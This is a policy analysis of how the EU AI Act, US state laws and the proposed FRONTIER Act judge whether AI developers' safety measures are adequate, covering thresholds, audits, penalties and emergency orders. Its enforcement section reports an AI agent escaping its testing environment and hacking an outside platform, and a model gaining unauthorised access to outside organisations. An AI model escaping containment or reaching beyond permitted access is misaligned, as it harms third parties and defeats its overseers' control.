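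The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess it again. It must also explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It must give its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

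The Code does not set the tiers or the size of the margin. Another developer could choose 75 percent for the same questions, with a margin of 5 points, and release a model that the first developer would have held back. A compliance audit would find nothing wrong with either company if each followed its own safety framework, so the AI Office would have to assess adequacy to know whether the more lenient criteria are good enough.

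### What the AI Office can do if it disagrees

The AI Office alone enforces these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, so developers do not face different national regulators. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" and has held since 2025. In these, officials can tell a developer that its margin looks too small before anyone alleges a violation. This helps the developer plan, but other companies learn little because the dialogues are private.

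The AI Office's formal enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can request documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and require the developer to correct a violation or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

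If the AI Office doubted the 75 percent threshold, it could first ask for the research behind it and then run its own tests. It could order new safeguards based on those tests only if they raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The developer could offer binding commitments instead, or challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, so a model may have millions of users before the dispute is resolved.

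Such tests require specialists. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duty to assess and mitigate that risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, described the earlier supervision as very cooperative and thought the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and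 were a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

They followed several security incidents at AI companies over the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that companies should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

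In October the Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office sent these questions to the two companies because it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Seyfferth's *Laut Bloomberg* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by December 5 the EU was preparing proceedings against both companies.

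The incidents may not produce a ruling on acceptable risk. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. This is probably because the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and a company may test a model for months before it does so. The Code applies its acceptance test to development as well as release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. If the EU's case fails on this point, developers will still not know whether their criteria for acceptable risk were good enough.

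### Proposals to put numbers on acceptable risk

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators replace these case-by-case judgments with a measured limit, using a certificate modelled on aviation. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then show whether a system stayed below that limit. Article 9 currently lets each provider choose its own thresholds for testing.

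Their test does not need access to a system's inner workings. For a car's emergency brake, the tester might start with a photograph of a pedestrian and create many slightly altered copies, with added glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, the tester records how confident the system is in the wrong answer it rates most likely. The tester then fits a bell curve to the results and uses it to estimate how often the system would make a mistake. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for error. On small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answer, which researchers could calculate for those networks.

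The amount of testing depends heavily on the limit. Levy and Perl's example for the brake is one failure in a billion hours. They calculate the margin for error with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. If the tester wants 99 percent confidence and a margin of one in a billion, the number of photographs, n, must be at least:

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a billion photographs a second, that would take more than 70 years. A more efficient formula for pass-or-fail tests would still require about 4.6 billion tests without a failure, but only about 4,600 if the limit were one failure in 1,000. The method therefore looks practical for modest limits but not for the very low limits used in aviation. Levy and Perl presented the brake as a proof of concept and have not certified a real one.

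The certificate also covers only some kinds of harm. For the software that ranks job applicants, it could show that a change of font or a spelling mistake rarely alters someone's position. A program that consistently ranked women too low would still pass the test, because its answers would be stable. Levy and Perl acknowledged that their method does not measure fairness. It also leaves out deliberate attacks, which are central to the risk that someone will use a general-purpose model to make a weapon. With language models, the results often do not follow a bell curve when testers add typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one comparison, the estimates were still accurate to within 0.2 percentage points.

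A numerical limit is also ambiguous unless the regulator says what it counts. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, pointed out that it does not explain how to measure or combine them. Suppose the software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant once in every 1,000 applications. The risk sounds small for one application, but at the same error rate, a qualified person who sends 200 applications has about an 18 percent chance of at least one wrongful rejection, if the errors are independent. An employer that receives 100,000 applications from qualified people should expect about 100 wrongful rejections.

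Gasiola and colleagues thought that regulators could measure risk numerically and still protect fundamental rights if they considered the severity of the harm first, so that a low probability did not automatically excuse a grave violation. They warned against letting companies choose the method, because a company could pick whichever calculation made its system look safest, a practice they called "risk hacking". The Act lets providers in the listed areas argue that their own systems are not high-risk, and they worried mainly that a company would use such a calculation to do this and avoid Article 9 altogether.

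## US state laws that require a published safety framework but not an adequate one

Legislators in California and New York first tried to hold developers of advanced AI models to a general standard of safety. The laws they passed, and a third in Illinois, instead require each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but do not require the framework to be adequate.

### The standards that legislators dropped

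California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from posing an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. It would have barred them from releasing a model while such a risk remained. As in negligence law, developers would have had to guess what a court might later demand.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but probably not because of those words. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, the bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. In the part of the veto message that CSIS quotes, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom then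 convened experts to propose a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Their report emphasised transparency.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, included a similar ban. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. To prevent empty promises, the version published by the New York State Senate also required developers to state their compliance requirements with "sufficient detail and specificity".

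Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one modelled on California's new law. It dropped the ban and the requirement for specificity. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

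### What the three laws require

The main duties in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), enacted in 2025, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its cybersecurity. New York and Illinois copied the list of subjects almost word for word.

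| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the developer must publish | How it "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same subjects | How it "approaches" the same subjects |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the framework be adequate? | No | No | No |
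| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year, for compliance |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws require a developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model. The developer therefore judges adequacy itself, by its own criteria. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but they do not specify how unlikely a developer must make one.

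California and New York kept a little of the older approach in their legislative findings, which state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". These findings impose no duty, but all three laws leave other legal obligations in place, so someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence. A court might then decide that a developer had followed its framework and still failed to take reasonable care.

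Illinois went furthest with SB 315, the first of these state laws to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. CSIS found that legislators in California and New York had also considered requiring outside audits or evaluations. California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York legislators removed one from their bill after fierce opposition.

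The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have access to technical experts and bars it from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", how it deviated from the law's requirements, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

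This is a compliance audit, so an auditor could object if a framework left out one of the ten subjects or if the developer ignored its own thresholds. But the law gives the auditor no basis for finding a violation merely because those thresholds were too lax.

### A weak framework can be lawful

Suppose one developer promises that its filter will block at least 99 percent of test requests for help making a biological weapon, but the filter blocks only 98 percent. A second developer promises to use whatever safeguards it considers appropriate, and its filter blocks 80 percent. The first developer has broken its framework and could be fined. The second probably hasn't broken its own, although its model is more dangerous. An auditor in Illinois would have to report the first developer's shortfall but might have nothing to report about the second.

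Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the state would have asked whether either model posed an unreasonable risk. It would have been more likely to sue the second developer, but neither developer could have been sure before release how the state would judge its model.

The enacted laws remove much of that uncertainty because a developer writes its own commitments. It can also change them, though it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The laws set no test for the justification. Most of the other duties are specific rules. For example, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

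There is a reasonable case for requiring only publication at first. Legislators who do not know which safeguards work can learn from what companies publish, and employees and journalists can compare a company's conduct with its promises. But the proposal that Schuett and colleagues discussed combined this learning with a broad duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and the states left out that duty.

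### What companies have promised

The effect of these laws depends on what the frameworks contain. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Their 65 criteria fell into four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its own decisions. A company scored 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50 percent if it addressed it moderately well but left important gaps, and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be, and weighted the four groups equally.

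Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 51 percent. Scores were lowest on the risk analysis criteria, which include deciding how much risk to accept. That same company would have scored only 28 percent on them.

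These percentages depend heavily on the criteria. Stelling and colleagues adapted the criteria from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, using an earlier proposal that three of the researchers had co-written, and called the result an "aspirational" benchmark. A score of 34 percent therefore does not mean that a framework is a third of the way to being adequate. The criteria also affect the rankings. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, by 21 percent to 20, but the website AI Lab Watch, whose scores also cover what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The researchers disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their study.

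The researchers also did not judge whether a commitment was a good one. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores better reflect how much a company has committed to do, which is also what the state laws enforce.

The frameworks' wording is stronger evidence than the totals because it does not depend on the weights. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars, but the company did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. It left all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept residual risk. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards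 against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users could bypass them.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that such vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, assess whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it has kept its word. A developer can therefore predict the state's requirements much better than the state can predict the developer's actions.

### Do the laws reward vague promises?

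A developer takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one, and the law does not reward it for being clearer. If a developer promises to block 99 percent of requests and has a 10 percent chance of falling short once in a year, its expected fine in California is at most $100,000. A developer that promises only what it considers appropriate faces almost no such risk.

The incentive may be small, because a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company these duties cover. But the laws do not define what counts as one violation, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that a state might be able to pursue several violations in a single day. Bad publicity could also cost a developer more than the fine.

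Some companies have made their frameworks vaguer, though it is hard to attribute this to the laws. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations, but in August it wrote only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 pace. In September 2025 it replaced that benchmark with unspecified "historical rates". Both changes came before Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. Competition could explain them, or a company may have found that its original threshold was a poor one.

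In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its existing safety policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. A company that feared liability might well put fewer promises in a document written for compliance, but Anthropic might also have just covered what the law required. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause unilaterally from its main policy and explained the change at length. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework in this way if it publishes its reasons.

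Companies have several reasons to make their frameworks precise. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" gives its attorney general an argument against a vague framework. The state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice must define measurable tiers of risk for the AI Office, and if it publishes the same framework in the United States, it becomes liable there for breaking those more precise promises.

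Vague wording can also backfire. If a developer promises "appropriate safeguards", a state could argue in court that blocking 80 percent of dangerous requests was not appropriate. The judge would face much the same question that legislators avoided when they dropped "unreasonable risk". A lawyer could reduce this danger by writing "safeguards that we consider appropriate".

A state could remove much of the advantage developers get from writing vague frameworks by restoring the original RAISE Act's requirement for specific commitments. But a developer could comply by promising to block at least 50 percent of dangerous requests, which would make its framework easy to audit but still too weak.

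### Enforcement

Of the three framework duties, only California's has applied during 2026. The state's attorney general is the only one who can sue for the penalties. From January 1, 2027, California must publish annual summaries of the safety incidents and employee reports it has reviewed, but the summaries will not identify companies.

The easiest cases to bring will concern clear promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. SB 53 was not yet law. If a large developer did the same in California now, the state could seek penalties without showing that the model was unsafe, both for breaking the framework and for failing to publish the report that SB 53 requires with each new model.

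New York can begin enforcing its law in January 2027. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, unless Congress overrides the state laws before then.

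## What the FRONTIER Act means by acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act would override much of these state laws. It would also restore a test of whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which legislators had left out of the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. Under the bill, private auditors would judge whether the largest developers had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for their models' benefits to outweigh the risk that remained.

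### Support and progress in Congress

The bill began as part of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June and spent seven weeks revising after criticism. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft but endorsed the bill, according to *ICYMI*, a release from Trahan's office. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift", according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office. On September 15, an OpenAI executive said the company supported parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

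The House sent the bill to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Later that month, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer pressed House leaders to act, according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). On November 19, Beyer and other members launched an AI safety caucus that plans to promote bipartisan legislation, so the bill may have to compete with other proposals. Seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans. Smalley (2026) considered this notable in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* because the White House has opposed regulating AI.

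### Three tiers of developer

Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Many of its duties fit that description, and they depend on a developer's size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures size by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

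| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
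| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor with a Commerce Department licence, for continuing adequacy assessments |

A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a tier. A company that had spent $30 billion but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework.

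The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

### The benefit–risk test

The bill defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This tells an auditor what the safeguards must be adequate for, but it does not supply a number. The auditor must consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the catastrophes. The simplest method is to multiply each outcome by its probability and compare the totals:

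expected benefits > expected loss from catastrophes

The bill does not require this arithmetic. An auditor could reasonably give extra weight to a disaster from which society might never recover.

Only some harms count against a model. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident as large as those in the state laws, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must have done one of three things:

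- given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

If criminals used a model in 2,000 separate frauds that each cost $1 million, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would be large enough to count. The bill sets no similar minimum size for benefits, so an auditor could weigh all the benefits, however small, against only the largest disasters.

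### A worked example

Consider an imaginary Model A, which produces $100 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected annual loss is:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The benefits are ten times the expected loss, so the model passes. Suppose its developer could remove 90 percent of the risk with a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year, cutting the expected loss from $10 billion to $1 billion. The bill's test would not require the safeguard, because the model passes without it. A test that weighed the cost and benefit of each extra safeguard would require it, as would the British rule that companies reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable.

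The bill's test allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. Model A would pass with any annual chance of disaster below 10 percent. At 9 percent, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be about 61 percent.

Two less useful models show how the tests differ.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual benefits | $100bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| Expected annual loss | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
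| Best available safeguard | Prevents $9bn of loss for $1bn | Prevents $9bn of loss for $1bn | Prevents $5bn of loss for $20bn |
| Result under the bill's test | Passes without the safeguard | Passes only with the safeguard | Fails with or without it |
| Would a test of each safeguard require it? | Yes | Yes | No |

Under a test of individual safeguards alone, Model C's developer could refuse the only safeguard as too expensive and still release a model that did more harm than good. A legislature could avoid both problems by requiring developers to pass both tests, roughly as Article 9 of the EU AI Act does.

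Another part of the bill might still lead Model A's developer to adopt the safeguard. A safety framework must describe how the developer incorporates widely accepted best practices for reducing risk, so the developer would struggle to justify leaving out a safeguard that all its competitors used. This requirement would not help with a new safeguard that few companies had adopted.

### What the definition leaves open

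An auditor would first need a probability of disaster, and experts may disagree widely about it. Suppose four experts put Model A's annual chance of disaster at 1 percent and a fifth puts it at 50 percent. The model passes if the auditor uses the median estimate, 1 percent, but fails if the auditor uses the average, 10.8 percent. The bill does not specify which figure to use. The words "adequate to ensure" could support a cautious reading, under which the benefits must outweigh the risk even on a pessimistic estimate. But the bill also refers to "anticipated" benefits, which suggests a reasonable forecast is enough.

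The bill does not specify which benefits count either. Model A's $100 billion might include the developer's profits, customers' savings and medical discoveries that could be years away. The result also depends on what the auditor compares the model with. If a competitor's model already provided $95 billion of the same benefits, Model A would add only $5 billion, less than its expected loss. The developer could reply that Model A added little risk too, because an attacker could have used the competitor's model instead.

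A comparison of totals also ignores whether the people who benefit are the ones at risk. To compare deaths with financial benefits, the auditor has to put a dollar value on each life. An attack that killed 10,000 people would count as a $100 billion loss at $10 million per life, but a $50 billion loss at $5 million. The bill's coverage of models in "interstate or foreign commerce" does not settle whether benefits and deaths abroad count, because lawmakers use such phrases mainly to establish Congress's power to regulate.

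The choice of time period could reverse the result, especially if a developer publishes a model's weights. Suppose Model A is useful for two years before better models replace it, but criminals can use copies for 30 years, and the chance of disaster is the same each year. Over the first two years, the benefits are $200 billion and the expected loss is $20 billion. Over 30 years, the benefits are still $200 billion, but the expected loss is $300 billion if the auditor doesn't discount future losses.

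The Commerce Department could answer some of these questions when it sets minimum requirements for assessments. If it does not, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either misreading the law.

### Whether a developer must meet the test

A developer would apparently not face a fine just because its safeguards fell short of the acceptable level. The bill requires very large developers to hire an auditor to assess whether their safeguards meet that level, but it does not directly require them to meet it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this test the "benchmark for IVO assessment".

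The penalty clause for these developers covers failures to retain an auditor, give it access, respond to its reports, obtain extra assessments that the government orders, or publish the findings. It also covers material misrepresentations in developers' post-assessment reports to the government. It does not cover inadequate mitigation. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one that lasted a year could lead to $365 million in fines. The clause also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It cites a provision that lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, which places no duty on developers, but omits the next provision, which requires developers to keep records.

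If an auditor recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether those steps are adequate, and the developer sends the opinion to the Commerce Department. A developer that planned to do very little could probably avoid a fine by saying so, but if it promised a correction it did not intend to make, the government could fine it for the false statement.

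Regulations might create a stronger duty. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That requirement appears among the provisions on auditors, so the rules may concern only auditors' own failings. Even if they also cover developers, the penalty clause does not mention breaches of them.

The department might have more success through safety frameworks. It must set minimum requirements for them within 180 days, and a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million a day. If the department required every developer to promise in its framework to reach the acceptable level, a developer that missed it would also break its framework. Developers would probably object that Congress had asked them to describe how they manage risk, not to guarantee a result. They could also note that the section creating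 the framework duty never mentions the department's minimum requirements, although the sponsors' summary states that frameworks must conform to them.

Without such a rule, a developer's incentive to improve its safeguards would come mainly from publicity and the threat of lawsuits. Because a shortfall carries no direct penalty, developers are more likely to take too little care than too much.

### Emergency orders

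The bill sets a separate test for suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The definition does not mention benefits, and the Secretary's power covers all three tiers.

A catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, and Model A's 1 percent annual chance of disaster arguably meets that definition today. The Secretary might therefore claim the power to suspend a model that had passed the benefit–risk test. A court would probably require evidence that the disaster was close, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add almost nothing. After *Loper Bright*, the court would interpret that word without deferring to the Secretary.

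The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. After receiving the order, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define that phrase.

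A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly, each time with a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk is no longer imminent or the developer has met the order's conditions. Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to 10 years in prison.

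Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A developer might therefore have to withdraw a model for 45 days before a judge considered whether the order was justified. If the provisional order expired and no final order followed, the developer might never get a ruling on that question. The federal district court in Washington would review final orders under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. An order would remain in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

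The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An auditor that found such a risk in a model with inadequate safeguards would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act. If an auditor found that a model's risks outweighed its benefits but no disaster was imminent, the developer could apparently keep selling it.

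### Who should weigh the benefits and risks

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that developers would themselves weigh the benefits and drawbacks of release, even though they have a strong incentive to release risky models. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed the emergency powers but thought Congress should debate whether to leave the initial decision to companies.

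ARI is right about the initial decision to release a model. Nobody has to approve a model before release, and an auditor may report as rarely as every six months, so millions of people could be using a model before an auditor judged it. Developers must describe their risk thresholds and how they decide whether to deploy a model, but they choose the thresholds themselves, and the bill does not require them to apply the benefit–risk test to that decision. ARI's objection is weaker after release, because the auditor would make its own judgment and the developer would have to publish a summary of the findings.

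In a separate proposal, ARI argued that the government should make these assessments at first, because an independent private market does not yet exist. Approved private bodies could take over gradually, while the government kept the power to step in. Developers would initially have one set of official decisions to study instead of several auditors' methods.

The bill's supporters make the usual argument for flexibility, that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, favoured competing auditors who are accountable for results, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation thought auditors could adapt as the technology did. *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defended the June draft on the same ground, calling private auditors "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

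This is a good argument against writing particular tests or filters into a statute, but a less convincing one for leaving open whose benefits count or over what period. The answers need not change when models improve, so Congress could settle those questions now and still let auditors update their tests.

### What would happen to state laws

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill's preemption is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses and individuals use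 AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A state could argue from the word "new" that obligations already in force are protected, but the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such requirements, which suggests that it covers existing laws too.

On the sponsors' reading, state requirements could end well before federal ones replaced them. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its framework requirement, but the federal requirement would not begin until January 2028. The largest developers would not need a licensed auditor until at least a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first auditor with room for clients. If the department licensed that auditor at the end of 2027, developers would have until the end of 2028.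 ARI and AVERI, an AI auditing research institute that otherwise praised the bill, objected to this gap.

Some developers could be subject to neither the federal framework requirement nor a similar state one. The federal requirement covers only large frontier developers, but the limits on state law protect developers of any AI model. A state therefore could not require a smaller company to publish how it manages catastrophic risk.

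If state attorneys general opt in, the bill would let them sue under the federal law and seek the same fines as the US Attorney General. It might also leave states free to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, the kind of general safety standard that California and New York abandoned, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would probably argue that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme, and a court might agree. Ordinary negligence law would be more likely to survive, because the bill expressly preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. A jury could then find that Model A's developer was careless to refuse the $1 billion safeguard, even if a federally licensed auditor had found its mitigation acceptable.

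## How the FRONTIER Act would license the auditors who judge adequacy

Under the FRONTIER Act, a private auditor rather than the Commerce Department would normally decide whether a developer's safeguards pass the benefit–risk test. The developer would choose and hire this auditor, called an independent verification organization (IVO). The department would decide who may act as an IVO, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the licensing system.

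### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

The largest developers would need both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. A developer that promised to block only half of all requests for help with a biological weapon, and kept that promise, would pass the audit but could fail the assessment.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
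| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Who does it | A competent third party, without a licence | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Payment | May not depend on the result | Left to conflict-of-interest rules |

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compared checking compliance and judging adequacy to grading an essay. A professor can see quickly whether a student answered the question, but needs much longer to judge the argument. The comparison works best when the developer's promises in its framework are precise. If a developer has promised only "appropriate" safeguards, a compliance auditor must form some view of what is appropriate in order to check the promise.

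### Getting a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue rules on licensing. Each applicant would submit a plan describing:

- the tests, metrics and methods it would use to judge adequacy;
- how it would recommend corrections and check that developers made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors.

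Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation.

No plan could meet the requirement if it were taken literally. An IVO can recommend a better filter, but only the developer can install it, and a list of subcontractors cannot ensure that any model is safe. A court would probably read the requirement as calling for a plan good enough to find shortfalls and identify remedies. Even then, one weak element would justify a refusal.

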